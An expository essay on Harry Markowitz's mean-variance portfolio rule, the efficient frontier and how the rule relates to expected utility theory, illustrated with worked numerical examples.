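# Markowitz's Mean-Variance Portfolio Selection and Its Claimed Independence from Expected Utility

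## Expected utility, mean and variance

Mean-variance portfolio selection is a method of choosing investments by their mean, or expected, return and the variance of that return, which measures how widely the actual return may scatter around the mean. The American economist Harry Markowitz proposed it in *Portfolio Selection* (1952) as a rule for dividing money among securities. It has since become a standard framework for professional investors, and it is the source of the "efficient frontier" in finance textbooks, the curve of the best available combinations of mean and variance.

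Economics and statistics have a different standard for choice under risk, the expected utility maxim, which ranks options by the average utility they may bring. Johnstone and Lindley (2013), in *Mean-Variance and Expected Utility*, describe an odd division in which utility theory remains the standard of rational choice in the academic literature, but financial practitioners hardly know it. In a 1959 book, Markowitz wrote that there is "no inevitable connection" between the validity of the maxim and that of analysing portfolios by mean and variance. Whether he was right depends on how the two rules evaluate gambles.

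### Gambles and utility

In decision theory, a gamble is a probability distribution over amounts of money, that is, a list of the sums one might end up with and the chance of each. Lottery tickets, company shares and uninsured ships are all gambles in this sense.

Early mathematicians valued a gamble at its expected value, the sum of each possible payoff multiplied by its probability. The Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli challenged this practice in 1738 in *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk*. He imagined a very poor man with a ticket that pays either nothing or 20,000 ducats with equal probability, so its expected value is 10,000 ducats. Bernoulli thought the poor man would not be foolish to sell it for 9,000, but a rich man would be foolish to refuse it at that price. The two men agree about the odds and both act sensibly, so the ticket's worth must depend on what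 the money would do for its owner.

His remedy was to give every level of wealth a utility number and to average those numbers instead of the money. In modern notation, if a person may end up with the amounts x₁, x₂, …, xₙ with probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, and u is the person's utility function, then

EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

The expected utility maxim is to choose the option with the highest EU. The scale of u is arbitrary because doubling every utility, or adding seven to each, changes no choice.

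Bernoulli assumed that a small gain adds utility in inverse proportion to the wealth a person already has, which makes u a logarithm. In his example, a man who owns 100 ducats stakes 50 of them on a fair coin. He ends up with 50 or 150, an average of 100. His expected utility is ½ ln 50 + ½ ln 150, or about 4.46, while the utility of keeping the 100 ducats is ln 100, or about 4.61. The sure amount with a utility of 4.46 is √(50 × 150), a little under 87 ducats, which economists call the certainty equivalent of the gamble. Under the logarithmic rule, the fair bet is therefore as bad for him as losing more than 13 ducats. For a man who starts with 200 ducats, the same bet is as bad as losing only about six.

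The logarithm is concave, meaning that it keeps rising but gets flatter, so the 50 ducats lost matter more than the 50 won. A straight line between two points on such a curve lies below the curve. The expected utility of a two-outcome gamble lies on the line, and the utility of its mean lies on the curve directly above. A person with a concave utility function therefore never prefers a gamble to receiving its mean for certain, which is the usual definition of risk aversion. *Diversification Preferences in the Theory of Choice* (De Giorgi and Mahmoud, 2015) sets out the standard result that an expected utility maximiser is risk averse if and only if u is concave. In other theories of choice, risk aversion and a concave u are not equivalent.

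Bernoulli also applied the rule to insurance. A Petersburg merchant has goods coming from Amsterdam that will sell for 10,000 rubles if they arrive. Five ships in a hundred sink on the route, so the average loss is 500 rubles, but the insurer charges 800. Under the logarithmic rule, the merchant should buy the insurance only if his other wealth is below about 5,043 rubles.

### Why the average?

None of this explains why a rational person should care about the *average* of utility. One could just as well subtract a penalty for its spread from the average. For two centuries the expected utility maxim was only a plausible formula.

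In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived the expected utility hypothesis from conditions on preferences in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. Machina (2008), in *Expected Utility Hypothesis*, gives these conditions in their now usual form, as four axioms. Completeness requires that, given any two gambles, a person prefers one or finds them equally good. Transitivity requires that someone who ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, also ranks A at least as high as C. Continuity requires that if B lies between A and C in the person's ranking, then some probability mixture of A and C, meaning a lottery that gives A with a certain probability and C otherwise, is exactly as good as B.

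The last axiom, independence, is the disputed one. If a person ranks gamble A at least as high as gamble B, then a probability mixture of A with any third gamble C must rank at least as high as the mixture of B with C at the same probability. Machina illustrates this with a coin toss. Tails brings C, and before the toss the person chooses whether heads will bring A or B. The choice matters only if the coin lands heads, and then the person is in effect choosing between A and B, so the preference ought to be the same as it would be without the coin.

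A small example shows how the expected utility maxim follows. Suppose a person may receive 0, 40 or 100, and set the utility of 0 at 0 and the utility of 100 at 1. By continuity, there is some chance of winning 100, with nothing otherwise, that this person finds exactly as good as 40 for certain. If that chance is 60 per cent, the utility of 40 is 0.6. Now consider a gamble with a 50 per cent chance of 40, a 25 per cent chance of 100 and a 25 per cent chance of nothing. Independence lets us replace the 40 with its equivalent, the 60 per cent chance of 100. The gamble then becomes a simple bet on 100 with a winning chance of 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.55, which is also the expected utility of the original gamble. Every gamble over these amounts can be reduced to a bet of this kind, and a person who prefers 100 to nothing will want the bet with the best chance of winning. This person would therefore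 rather have the sure 40 (utility 0.6) than the gamble (0.55), even though the gamble pays 45 on average.

The expected utility maxim is therefore a theorem, and anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one of the axioms, in practice usually independence. Von Neumann and Morgenstern used independence without listing it as an axiom, as Edmond Malinvaud observed in 1952, and the economists William Baumol and Paul Samuelson at first saw no reason to accept their conclusion. Marschak's *Rational Behavior, Uncertain Prospects, and Measurable Utility* (1950) was among the first works to derive the maxim from explicit postulates of rational choice. The matter was barely settled when Markowitz published his article in 1952. Whether people actually obey the independence axiom is a separate question. The Allais paradox, which dates from 1953, is a pair of choices in which many people violate it.

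Von Neumann and Morgenstern worked with known probabilities, like those of dice, but the probabilities of stock returns are not known. In 1954 the American statistician Leonard Savage addressed this problem by starting from a person's preferences among acts, which are plans whose results depend on how the world turns out. From axioms on those preferences he derived both a utility function and the person's own probabilities. He replaced the independence axiom with the sure-thing principle, which says that if two acts have the same result whenever some event fails to happen, the choice between them should not depend on what that shared result is. Machina notes that virtually all real investment and insurance decisions are of the kind Savage studied, and that a householder and an insurer can trade without agreeing on the chance of an earthquake. Markowitz's method also needs personal probabilities,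 since he describes the first stage of selecting a portfolio as ending in beliefs about how securities will perform.

The axioms do not imply that more money is better. As Johnstone and Lindley point out, this requires the separate assumption that u is increasing. Economists can also compare gambles on this basis without mentioning utility. Gamble A has first-order stochastic dominance over gamble B if, for every amount, A's chance of exceeding it is at least as high as B's, and for some amount it is higher.

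### Mean, variance and covariance

The mean μ of a gamble is its expected value. The variance σ² is the average squared distance from the mean:

σ² = p₁(x₁ − μ)² + p₂(x₂ − μ)² + … + pₙ(xₙ − μ)².

Its square root σ, the standard deviation, is in the same units as the money itself.

Suppose one toss of a fair coin decides two gambles. Gamble A pays 100 on heads and nothing on tails. Gamble B pays 20 on heads and 120 on tails. A has a mean of 50 and B has a mean of 70. Every payment is 50 away from its gamble's mean, so both gambles have a variance of 2,500 and a standard deviation of 50.

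These figures don't show that A pays well just when B pays badly. The covariance σ_AB captures this. It is the average, over the possible outcomes, of A's signed distance from its mean times B's signed distance from its mean. The product is 50 × (−50) on heads and (−50) × 50 on tails, so the covariance is −2,500. It would be positive if the two tended to rise and fall together, and it is zero if they are independent.

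An investor who puts a fraction w of the money in A and the rest in B holds a portfolio with

mean = wμ_A + (1 − w)μ_B,

variance = w²σ_A² + (1 − w)²σ_B² + 2w(1 − w)σ_AB.

For a portfolio of many securities, the mean is the weighted average of the securities' means, and the variance is the sum of wᵢwⱼσᵢⱼ over all pairs i and j, where σᵢᵢ is the variance of security i.

A mean-variance rule ranks gambles by μ and σ² alone, preferring a higher mean and a lower variance. The simplest version scores each gamble by its mean minus a constant times its variance. Any such rule ignores all other features of a gamble's distribution. For example, a gamble that pays 25 with a chance of 80 per cent and 150 with a chance of 20 per cent has a mean of 50 and a variance of 2,500, the same as A's, so every mean-variance rule ranks the two equally. Someone with 100 in savings and logarithmic utility would prefer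 the new gamble, which is worth about 44 to them, to A, which is worth only about 41.

### Two ways to mix

There are two different ways to combine gambles A and B half and half. A portfolio mix splits the money between them, so the investor receives half of A's payoff plus half of B's. A probability mixture uses a second coin to pick one of them, and the investor receives its full payoff.

| | Possible payments | Mean | Variance |
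|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 on heads, 0 on tails | 50 | 2,500 |
| B | 20 on heads, 120 on tails | 70 | 2,500 |
| Portfolio mix, half each | 60 on heads, 60 on tails | 60 | 0 |
| Probability mixture, half each | 0, 20, 100 or 120, chance ¼ each | 60 | 2,600 |

The means agree and the variances could hardly be further apart. The portfolio mix has no risk at all, because the losses on one side cancel the gains on the other. The probability mixture is riskier than either of its ingredients. When the mixture gives A with probability α, its variance is

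ασ_A² + (1 − α)σ_B² + α(1 − α)(μ_A − μ_B)².

The covariance drops out because the investor never holds both gambles at once. A term for the distance between the two means replaces it, reflecting the added uncertainty about which gamble the investor will get.

Mixing portfolios and mixing probabilities are easy to confuse because theorists write both as αA + (1 − α)B. Laeven and Stadje (2023), in *A Rank-Dependent Theory for Decision under Risk and Ambiguity*, call the first outcome-wise and the second probability-wise. The independence axiom applies to probability mixtures. In 1987 the economist Menahem Yaari applied it instead to portfolio mixes, restricted to gambles that rise and fall together, and arrived at a different theory of choice, in which attitudes to risk no longer come from the curvature of a utility function.

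Under the expected utility maxim, a probability mixture that yields gamble A with probability α and gamble B otherwise has an expected utility of α times that of A plus 1 − α times that of B. If A and B are equally good, every probability mixture of them is just as good, but a portfolio that holds part of each can be better than both. Bernoulli's example is a merchant with 4,000 ducats at home and 8,000 ducats' worth of goods abroad, at a time when one ship in ten is lost. With logarithmic utility, the goods are worth 6,751 ducats to him if they all travel in one ship, and 7,033 if he splits them equally between two. Tossing a coin to decide which of the two ships should carry everything would leave their value at 6,751 ducats, because he would still have one chance in ten of losing all of them.

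If utility is concave, the portfolio mix is always at least as good as the probability mixture. In every state of the world, the probability mixture gives the average of two utilities, while the portfolio mix gives the utility of the average payment, which is at least as high. Investors make portfolio mixes, but the axiom behind the expected utility maxim is about probability mixtures.

That gap leaves room for Markowitz's 1959 statement. Could a rule based only on mean and variance be right even if the expected utility maxim is wrong, say because rationality does not require independence? And could such a rule be wrong even if the maxim is right?

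## Markowitz's 1952 rule for choosing a portfolio

Markowitz first argued for his rule in 1952 without mentioning the expected utility maxim, although he knew it well. In *Harry M. Markowitz*, an autobiographical note for his 1990 Nobel Prize, he recalls that as a student in Chicago he was particularly interested in the arguments of von Neumann, Morgenstern and Marschak about expected utility. Marschak and Savage were among his teachers. The idea for the article came to him while he was reading John Burr Williams's *The Theory of Investment Value*, which proposed that a share is worth the present value of its future dividends. Because future dividends are uncertain, Markowitz took this to mean *expected* dividends, and he saw that an investor who cared only about expected values would need to own only one security.

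*Portfolio Selection* grew out of that observation. It was unusually mathematical for its time. It has more than 20 equations, while five of the six articles in the same issue of *The Journal of Finance* had none (Fabozzi, Jacobs and Levy, 2024).

### The case against maximising expected return

The rule that Markowitz attacks first is to pick the portfolio with the highest discounted expected return, where discounting means marking down payments that lie further in the future. Let Rᵢ be the discounted expected return on a dollar in security i, and Xᵢ the fraction of the money that goes into it. The portfolio as a whole then has

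R = X₁R₁ + X₂R₂ + … + XₙRₙ.

This is a weighted average, so it can't exceed the highest Rᵢ. The investor therefore does best by putting everything into the security with that Rᵢ. If two securities tie for the highest, any split between them is only as good as either one alone.

A single security still comes out best if the investor discounts risky securities more heavily, or builds an allowance for risk into the expected returns, as the economist John Hicks had suggested. This holds however the investor arrives at each security's number, provided that the number does not depend on what else the investor owns. Markowitz states this condition in a footnote, but it is important because the risk that a holding adds depends on what else is in the portfolio. In the earlier coin-toss example, two risky gambles made a riskless portfolio. A figure fixed in advance for each security can't account for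 this.

Markowitz rejects the rule because "Diversification is both observed and sensible". If people do diversify, the rule fails as a description of investors, which he calls a hypothesis, and if they are right to do so, it also fails as advice, which he calls a maxim. He uses the phrase "does (or should)" throughout the article to cover both description and advice. He offers no argument that diversification is sensible and expects the reader to agree.

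Most readers will. The test rules out maximising expected money but not maximising expected utility, since Bernoulli's merchant, who has logarithmic utility, also gains by splitting his goods between two ships. Anyone who prefers mean and variance to expected utility needs some other reason.

### Why diversification can't remove all risk

Williams recommended diversifying across all the securities that share the highest expected return. The law of large numbers, by which the average of many independent results tends to settle near its expected value, would then make the actual yield almost equal to the expected one.

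Markowitz replies that the returns on securities are "too intercorrelated" for this. The formula for portfolio variance shows why. Suppose an investor puts equal amounts into n securities, each with variance σ², and every pair has the same covariance. The variance of the portfolio is

σ²/n + (1 − 1/n) × covariance.

As n grows, the first term shrinks towards zero and the second rises towards the covariance. Suppose each security has a standard deviation of 20 per cent. If their returns were uncorrelated, a portfolio of a hundred would have a standard deviation of 2 per cent. Correlation is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations, and it ranges from −1 to 1. If each pair has a correlation of 0.3, ten securities give a portfolio standard deviation of about 12.2 per cent and a hundred give about 11.1 per cent, but no number of them will bring it below 10.95 per cent.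 In *Markowitz Revisited*, Markowitz (1976) named this limit the "law of the average covariance".

Williams's advice also assumes that one portfolio has both the highest expected return and the lowest variance. These are usually different portfolios, so an investor has to accept more variance to get a higher expected return.

### The efficient frontier

Markowitz's mean-variance rule, which he calls the E-V rule (E for the mean, V for the variance), addresses this trade-off. The means and covariances come from the investor's beliefs, which Markowitz expects to be roughly consistent on important matters, though not in every detail.

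Given those beliefs, every possible portfolio has an E and a V, and these pairs form the attainable set. A portfolio is efficient if no other has a higher mean without more variance, or less variance without a lower mean. The pairs of efficient portfolios form the efficient frontier.

Two assets are enough for an example. Asset A has a mean return of 6 per cent and a standard deviation of 10 per cent, asset B has 10 and 20 per cent, and their returns are uncorrelated. If a fraction w of the money goes into B, then, in percentage units,

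E = 6 + 4w and V = 100(1 − w)² + 400w².

| Share in B | Mean (%) | Variance | Standard deviation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.0 | 100 | 10.0 |
| 10% | 6.4 | 85 | 9.2 |
| 20% | 6.8 | 80 | 8.9 |
| 40% | 7.6 | 100 | 10.0 |
| 60% | 8.4 | 160 | 12.6 |
| 100% | 10.0 | 400 | 20.0 |

An investor who holds only A can move a fifth of the money into the riskier asset and end up with a higher mean and less risk. A alone is therefore inefficient. With 40 per cent in B, the investor bears exactly the risk of A alone and expects 7.6 per cent instead of 6. The lowest variance comes at 20 per cent in B, and from there on, more return always costs more variance. The efficient portfolios are those with between 20 and 100 per cent in B. Substituting w = (E − 6)/4 into the formula for V gives the frontier as a curve,

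V = 80 + 31.25(E − 6.8)², for E from 6.8 to 10,

which is part of a parabola.

If the correlation between A and B is 0.5 or more, adding a little of B no longer lowers the variance, and A alone becomes efficient.

The E-V rule does not choose a point on the frontier. Holding only B is efficient, because no other portfolio has a mean of 10 per cent, but so is the cautious portfolio with 80 per cent in A. In Markowitz's scheme, the investor chooses among the attainable combinations of E and V, and a calculation then finds the portfolio that provides the chosen one. Another way to choose is to maximize E − kV, which penalizes variance. With k = 0.01, A alone scores 5, B alone scores 6, and the best portfolio has 60 per cent in B and scores 6.8. With k = 0.02, the best share of B falls to 40 per cent. The best share of B, the riskier asset, never falls below 20 per cent, however large k becomes.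 For k of 0.005 or less, the best portfolio is B alone, the same choice as under the rule that Markowitz rejected.

### Three securities on a flat page

Markowitz presents the general case geometrically. With three securities, the investor chooses only two fractions, X₁ and X₂, because the third is whatever remains. Each portfolio is therefore a point on a plane. Markowitz excludes short sales, in which an investor sells borrowed securities, so no fraction can be negative. The attainable portfolios fill a triangle, and each corner is a portfolio with all the money in one security.

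Suppose a third asset, C, has a mean of 8 per cent and a standard deviation of 20 per cent, and has no correlation with A or B. On its own, C is plainly worse than B, which has the same risk and a higher mean. Let X₁ be the share of A and X₂ the share of B. The portfolio's mean is E = 8 − 2X₁ + 2X₂. All portfolios with a given mean therefore lie on a straight line, which Markowitz calls an isomean line, and the isomean lines for different means are parallel. The variance is

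V = 100X₁² + 400X₂² + 400(1 − X₁ − X₂)².

Portfolios with a given variance lie on an ellipse, and the isovariance ellipses for different variances are nested around a common centre. The centre is the portfolio with the lowest variance, here two thirds in A and one sixth in each of B and C.

The best portfolio with a mean of, say, 8 per cent is the point of least variance on the 8 per cent isomean line, where the line touches an ellipse without crossing it. The points found this way for every mean lie on a straight line, which Markowitz calls the critical line. It is straight because V is quadratic in the shares, so the condition for its minimum is linear. In the example, an investor who follows the critical line from the centre towards higher means takes money out of A, and of every four dollars puts three into B and one into C.

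Eventually the share invested in A falls to zero, and the critical line leaves the triangle. The efficient path then turns and follows the edge where the investor holds only B and C, until it reaches the corner where everything is in B.

| Efficient portfolio | A | B | C | Mean (%) | Standard deviation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least variance | 66.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 7.0 | 8.2 |
| Halfway along the critical line | 33.3% | 41.7% | 25.0% | 8.2 | 10.3 |
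| Where the path turns | 0% | 66.7% | 33.3% | 9.3 | 14.9 |
| Highest mean | 0% | 100% | 0% | 10.0 | 20.0 |

C appears in every efficient portfolio except the last, although nobody would choose it over B as a single investment. An investor who wanted a mean of 9.3 per cent from A and B alone would have to accept a standard deviation of about 16.8 per cent, instead of 14.9 with C included. Whether a security belongs in a portfolio depends on the other securities in it, so a rule that scores securities one at a time would have rejected C.

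For any number of securities, the efficient portfolios form a chain of straight segments from the portfolio with the least variance to one with the highest mean. Plotting V against E for these portfolios gives a chain of parabola segments. In 1952 Markowitz drew the three- and four-security cases and left out the algebra. He published his method for larger numbers of securities, the critical line algorithm, in 1956, after learning optimisation techniques from George Dantzig at the RAND Corporation, a research institute.

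Allowing short sales makes the problem simpler, because the path has no edges to run into. For that case Constantinides and Malliaris (1995), in *Portfolio Theory*, derive a single formula,

V = (a − 2bE + cE²)/(ac − b²).

The numbers a, b and c come from the means and covariances. When the securities are uncorrelated, a is the sum of μᵢ²/σᵢ² over all securities, b the sum of μᵢ/σᵢ², and c the sum of 1/σᵢ². In the example a = 0.77, b = 0.105 and c = 0.015. The lowest possible variance is 1/c = 66.7, at a mean of b/c = 7 per cent, as in the first row of the table.

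### Why follow the rule?

Markowitz defends the rule as both a hypothesis and a maxim, mainly because it leads to diversification, which the expected-return rule never does. This is not true for every set of beliefs, since a single security could have a higher mean and a lower variance than any other portfolio. But for a wide range of beliefs, almost all efficient portfolios are diversified.

Markowitz also says that the rule gives the "right kind" of diversification for the "right reason". Investors spread their money across railways, utilities, mines and manufacturers, and do not consider sixty railway securities well diversified, because firms in the same industry tend to do badly at the same time. The E-V rule also favours spreading money across industries, because it takes account of covariances. Suppose that each security has a standard deviation of 20 per cent, and that the correlation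 is 0.6 between railways and 0.2 between firms in different industries. In equal holdings, sixty railways then have a standard deviation of about 15.6 per cent, while ten firms from ten industries have about 10.6 per cent, so the number of securities is a poor guide to diversification.

A further reason, Markowitz observes, is that most financial writing would change little in meaning if "yield" were replaced with "expected return" and "risk" with "variance of return". An investor who measures risk by the standard deviation, or by the standard deviation divided by the mean, would still choose an efficient portfolio. In the two-asset example, the ratio of standard deviation to mean is lowest with about 29 per cent in B, and that portfolio is on the frontier.

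The rule also fits the fact that dividing money between two portfolios of equal variance never raises the variance, and lowers it unless their returns are perfectly correlated. For example, A alone and the portfolio with 40 per cent in B both have a variance of 100. An investor who puts half the money in each has 20 per cent in B and a variance of 80.

These reasons make the rule plausible, based on what investors do, how they talk, and what seems prudent. None of them comes from axioms about rational preference, and Markowitz does not present the rule as a consequence of the expected utility maxim. Constantinides and Malliaris write that Markowitz used von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory to formulate and solve the portfolio problem in 1952 and 1959. That is true of the 1959 book, whose last part grounds portfolio selection in rational choice under uncertainty, but not of the 1952 article.

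Markowitz concluded that efficiency in E and V is perhaps "reasonable as a working hypothesis and a working maxim" for a great variety of investing institutions that like yield, dislike risk and wish to avoid gambling. He added that to use the rule in practice, an investor must want to act on it and must have reasonable estimates of the means and covariances. He suggested starting with past figures and correcting them with the judgement of practical men.

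### Earlier uses of mean and variance

The article contains no argument for variance over other measures of spread. In his autobiographical note, Markowitz says that variance "came to mind" and that the role of the covariances made the approach more plausible. Others had already used mean and variance, and one of them did argue for variance.

In *Money and the Theory of Assets* (1938), Marschak drew indifference curves for investments in terms of mean and variance. An indifference curve joins the pairs that an investor finds equally good. He did not solve the portfolio problem, and Constantinides and Malliaris count his work among those that touched on investment decisions only in passing. Markowitz later asked Marschak whether the stock market would make a reasonable dissertation topic. He wrote the dissertation at the Cowles Commission, a research group. Its staff statistician, Dickson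 Leavens, had written a study of diversification in 1945, which Dimand and Walter credit as the Commission's first to show that diversifying reduces risk.

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti came much closer in 1940. He considered an insurance company that can pass a share of each policy to a reinsurer, along with the same share of the premium. Passing on more reduces both the chance of ruin and the expected profit. De Finetti looked for the policies where giving up a certain amount of expected profit would reduce the chance of ruin the most. Pressacco, Serafini and Ziani (2019) go through his argument in *De Finetti and Markowitz mean variance approach to reinsurance and portfolio selection*. The company is ruined if its losses exceed its free capital W. If its profit is normally distributed with mean E and standard deviation σ, the chance of ruin depends only on (W + E)/σ and falls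 as this ratio rises. Among reinsurance plans with the same expected profit, the safest is therefore the one with the smallest σ. De Finetti used the variance because, under these conditions, minimizing it also minimizes the probability of ruin.

This argument doesn't involve utility, but it depends on the normal distribution. It resembles the "safety-first" rule that the economist A. D. Roy published in 1952, which also has no utility function. De Finetti's geometry has the same parallel planes and nested ellipsoids as Markowitz's, but he started from the highest mean, where the company keeps every policy, and worked down to the lowest variance.

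De Finetti's paper appeared in Italian in an actuarial journal at the start of the Second World War, and financial economists did not notice it for decades. In a 2006 article titled *De Finetti Scoops Markowitz*, Markowitz credited him with essentially proposing mean-variance analysis with correlated risks and with solving the reinsurance problem for uncorrelated risks. De Finetti had no algorithm for the correlated case, and Markowitz found that one of de Finetti's conjectures about it was wrong.

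### Fair bets and the third moment

Towards the end of the 1952 article, Markowitz explains why the E-V rule suits investment better than speculation. He considers an investor who maximises a quantity U that depends only on E and V, and that rises with E and falls with V. Such an investor, he says, will never accept an actuarially fair bet, meaning one in which the amount to be won times the chance of winning equals the amount to be lost times the chance of losing. A fair bet leaves E unchanged. If it has nothing to do with the investor's other holdings, it raises V, and so it lowers U. (A fair bet that pays off when the other holdings do badly is a different matter, since it can reduce V. It is really a form of insurance.)

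Some people do like fair bets, and even unfair ones, so Markowitz suggests that the third moment may be connected with a propensity to gamble. This is the average cubed distance from the mean:

M₃ = p₁(x₁ − E)³ + p₂(x₂ − E)³ + … + pₙ(xₙ − E)³.

Unlike squaring, cubing a deviation keeps its sign, so M₃ is positive for a gamble with a small chance of a large gain and negative for one with a small chance of a large loss.

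A lottery ticket costs 1 and has a 1 per cent chance of paying 100, so the buyer either gains 99 or loses 1. The buyer's gamble has a mean of 0, a variance of 99 and a third moment of 9,702. The seller's gamble has the same mean and variance, but a third moment of −9,702. An investor whose U depends on E and V alone must rank buying and selling the ticket equally, and will refuse both.

Now suppose that the investor maximises E − kV + sM₃. Buying the ticket adds 9,702s and subtracts 99k, so the investor will buy it if s is more than k/98. If s is smaller but still positive, the investor will buy some other fair ticket, because a larger prize at a smaller chance raises the third moment relative to the variance without limit. If s is negative, the investor will likewise accept some bets on the seller's side. Markowitz therefore needs to assume only that the third moment makes some difference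 to U to conclude that the investor would accept some fair bets.

Markowitz's investor refuses all fair bets, but so does a risk-averse follower of the expected utility maxim, as Johnstone and Lindley note. The two differ over how bad the bets are. For someone with logarithmic utility and savings of 200, buying the lottery ticket is as bad as a certain loss of about 0.19, and selling it is as bad as a certain loss of about 0.38. A concave utility function can thus take into account whether the unlikely large outcome is a gain or a loss.

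Markowitz's U is a function of E and V, not of an amount of money like Bernoulli's u. E and V already summarise all the outcomes, so U does not have to be averaged over them. An investor can have a U, such as E − kV, without ever considering the utility of 50 dollars or 100. Markowitz did not raise in the 1952 article the mathematical question of whether, for a given U, there is a function u whose average always ranks gambles the same way.

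## What Markowitz claimed about expected utility in 1959 and later

Markowitz worked out how his rule relates to expected utility a few years after the article. During 1955 and 1956 he spent nine months at Yale, where the Cowles Commission had become the Cowles Foundation. He wrote most of his 1959 book there, and in the interview *Ideas and Innovation across Multiple Disciplines* (2009) he recalls using the stay to think through the connection between mean-variance efficiency, expected utility and personal probability. The economist James Tobin had invited him, and in his autobiographical note Markowitz doubts that he would ever have written the book without the invitation.

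### The sentence on page 209

On page 209 of the book, Markowitz writes that the "validity" of the expected utility maxim has "no inevitable connection" with the validity of analysing portfolios by, for example, expected return and variance. Johnstone and Lindley print the sentence as an epigraph to their article, without the surrounding text. It is not clear from the sentence alone what kind of connection Markowitz was denying, or why.

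His use of "say" narrows the possibilities a little, because it makes mean and variance an example. The claim therefore also covers other ways of weighing return against risk, such as semivariance, which counts only results below the mean or some other chosen level. In the 2009 interview, Markowitz calls variance and semivariance "both my children" and says he would not try to talk anyone out of using semivariance.

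"Inevitable" is a cautious word too. It leaves room for a connection that holds under some conditions and fails under others.

The meaning of "validity" is less clear. In 1952 Markowitz had proposed the E-V rule both as a hypothesis about investors and as a maxim for them, and the quoted words could refer to either. A rule can describe investors badly and still be good advice.

### The argument in Part IV

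The last part of the same book, "Rational Choice Under Uncertainty" (chapters 10 to 13), connects the two rules. Markowitz (2012), in *Topics in Applied Investment Management*, calls the contents of this part his fundamental assumptions and goes through them chapter by chapter.

| Chapter | Situation | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | One decision, known odds | A rational person maximises expected utility |
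| 11 | Many decisions in sequence, known odds | The same holds for the whole sequence, and for each decision with a suitable utility function |
| 12 | Unknown odds | A rational person maximises expected utility using personal probabilities |
| 13 | Choosing a portfolio | A function of mean and variance comes close to expected utility if returns are not too spread out |

Chapter 10 follows von Neumann and Morgenstern in deriving the expected utility maxim from axioms about preference. Markowitz stresses that he means the maxim in Bernoulli's sense, in which each possible outcome has its own utility. People sometimes use "expected utility" for a score that combines risk and expected return, such as E − kV. In that sense, every mean-variance investor would be maximising expected utility by definition.

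Chapter 11 deals with investors who make a series of decisions, where this year's result affects what they can do next year. Essentially the same axioms imply that a rational person maximises expected utility for the series as a whole. Such a person can still decide one year at a time by using a "derived" utility function, an idea from the mathematician Richard Bellman. The derived utility of a given sum at the end of this year is the highest expected final utility that the person can reach starting with that sum.

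Suppose a carpenter has logarithmic utility for the money he will have in two years. If he has at least 100 after the first year, he can put 100 into a workshop that is sure to return 150 by the end of the second. Otherwise his money stays as it is. In the first year he must choose between a sure 90 and a coin toss for 70 or 110. If he uses the logarithms of these sums, the sure 90 is better, at 4.50 against 4.47. But with 110 he could pay for the workshop and finish with 160, so the derived utility of 110 is ln 160. The coin toss then has an expected utility of ½ ln 70 + ½ ln 160, or about 4.66, so he should take it. Both options have a mean of 90, so a mean-variance rule applied to the first year's money would pick the sure 90.

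In chapter 13, Markowitz approximates the derived utility function, so how well mean and variance serve an investor depends on the investor's later opportunities as well as their taste for risk.

In chapter 12 Markowitz drops the assumption that the odds are known. Following Savage, he adds a sure-thing principle to the axioms and concludes that a rational person uses "probability beliefs" where there are no objective probabilities. The person updates these beliefs by Bayes' rule, which raises the probability of a hypothesis when events turn out as it predicted.

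The means and variances for portfolio analysis come from the same beliefs. Suppose a fund gains 20 per cent in a good year and loses 10 per cent in a bad one, and an investor thinks the chance of a good year is equally likely to be 60 per cent or 40 per cent. The mean return is 8 per cent if the chance is 60 per cent and 2 per cent if it is 40 per cent, and the variance is 216 in both cases. The investor's own mean is therefore 5 per cent, and the investor's own variance is 225, because uncertainty about which mean is right adds 9 to the 216. Markowitz's 2012 essay gives the general formula, in which the variance an investor should use is the average of the variances under the different hypotheses plus the variance of the means.

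After one good year, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the optimistic hypothesis from 50 to 60 per cent. The investor's mean return rises to 5.6 per cent and the variance falls slightly to 224.6. An expected utility maximiser and an investor following the E-V rule would both use these new beliefs.

Markowitz returns to portfolios in chapter 13. He had observed in chapter 6 that, for logarithmic utility, a function of mean and variance comes close to expected utility when a portfolio's returns are not too spread out. He now extends this point to other utility functions. He also considers investors whose utility depends on more than the portfolio, such as people with other income that may rise and fall with the portfolio's returns.

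This part of the book starts from expected utility and uses it to justify mean and variance. Markowitz put it at the back because he feared that nobody who managed money would read a book that opened with axioms. Few people seem to have read it there, and in 2012 he joked that the financial theorists and practitioners who knew his fundamental assumptions were, to a first approximation, "a set of measure zero".

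### What the sentence could mean

Markowitz may have meant, as a point of logic, that a person can follow either rule without following the other. Examples are easy to find in both directions. Someone with 100 in savings and logarithmic utility follows the expected utility maxim but, as an earlier example showed, values two gambles with a mean of 50 and a variance of 2,500 at about 44 and 41, whereas any mean-variance rule would value them equally.

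In the other direction, suppose an investor scores gambles by E − 0.01V. A coin toss that wins 75 or loses 25 has a mean of 25 and a variance of 2,500, so it scores 0, the same as doing nothing. If a second coin decides whether the investor gets this gamble or nothing, the mean is 12.5 and the variance is about 1,406, so the score is about −1.6. The investor is indifferent between the gamble and nothing but would pay to avoid having a coin choose between them, which an expected utility maximiser would never do.

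A person with a quadratic utility function can also follow both rules at once. According to Johnstone and Lindley, the view that a mean-variance rule implies such a function goes back to page 288 of the 1959 book. The claim on page 209 is therefore logically sound, and it is consistent with all of Part IV.

One rule can be the only reason for relying on another that disagrees with it, so the point of logic does not establish the stronger claim that the case for choosing by mean and variance is independent of the case for expected utility. For example, a flat city map is accurate enough for a walk across town because the round earth is so large. Someone with no other reason to trust the map would lose that reason if they stopped believing the earth was round. Part IV uses expected utility to justify mean and variance in the same way, so if it were the whole case for them, that case would depend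 on the maxim. But Markowitz had already argued for the E-V rule in 1952, from diversification and from the way investors talk about risk, without using expected utility. Whether those arguments are sufficient by themselves is a separate question.

Markowitz may also have meant that, in practice, an investor who rejects expected utility can still use the efficient frontier, because calculating it requires means and covariances but no utility function. An investor who scores gambles by E − 0.01V, for example, violates the expected utility maxim, but this investor's best portfolio is always efficient.

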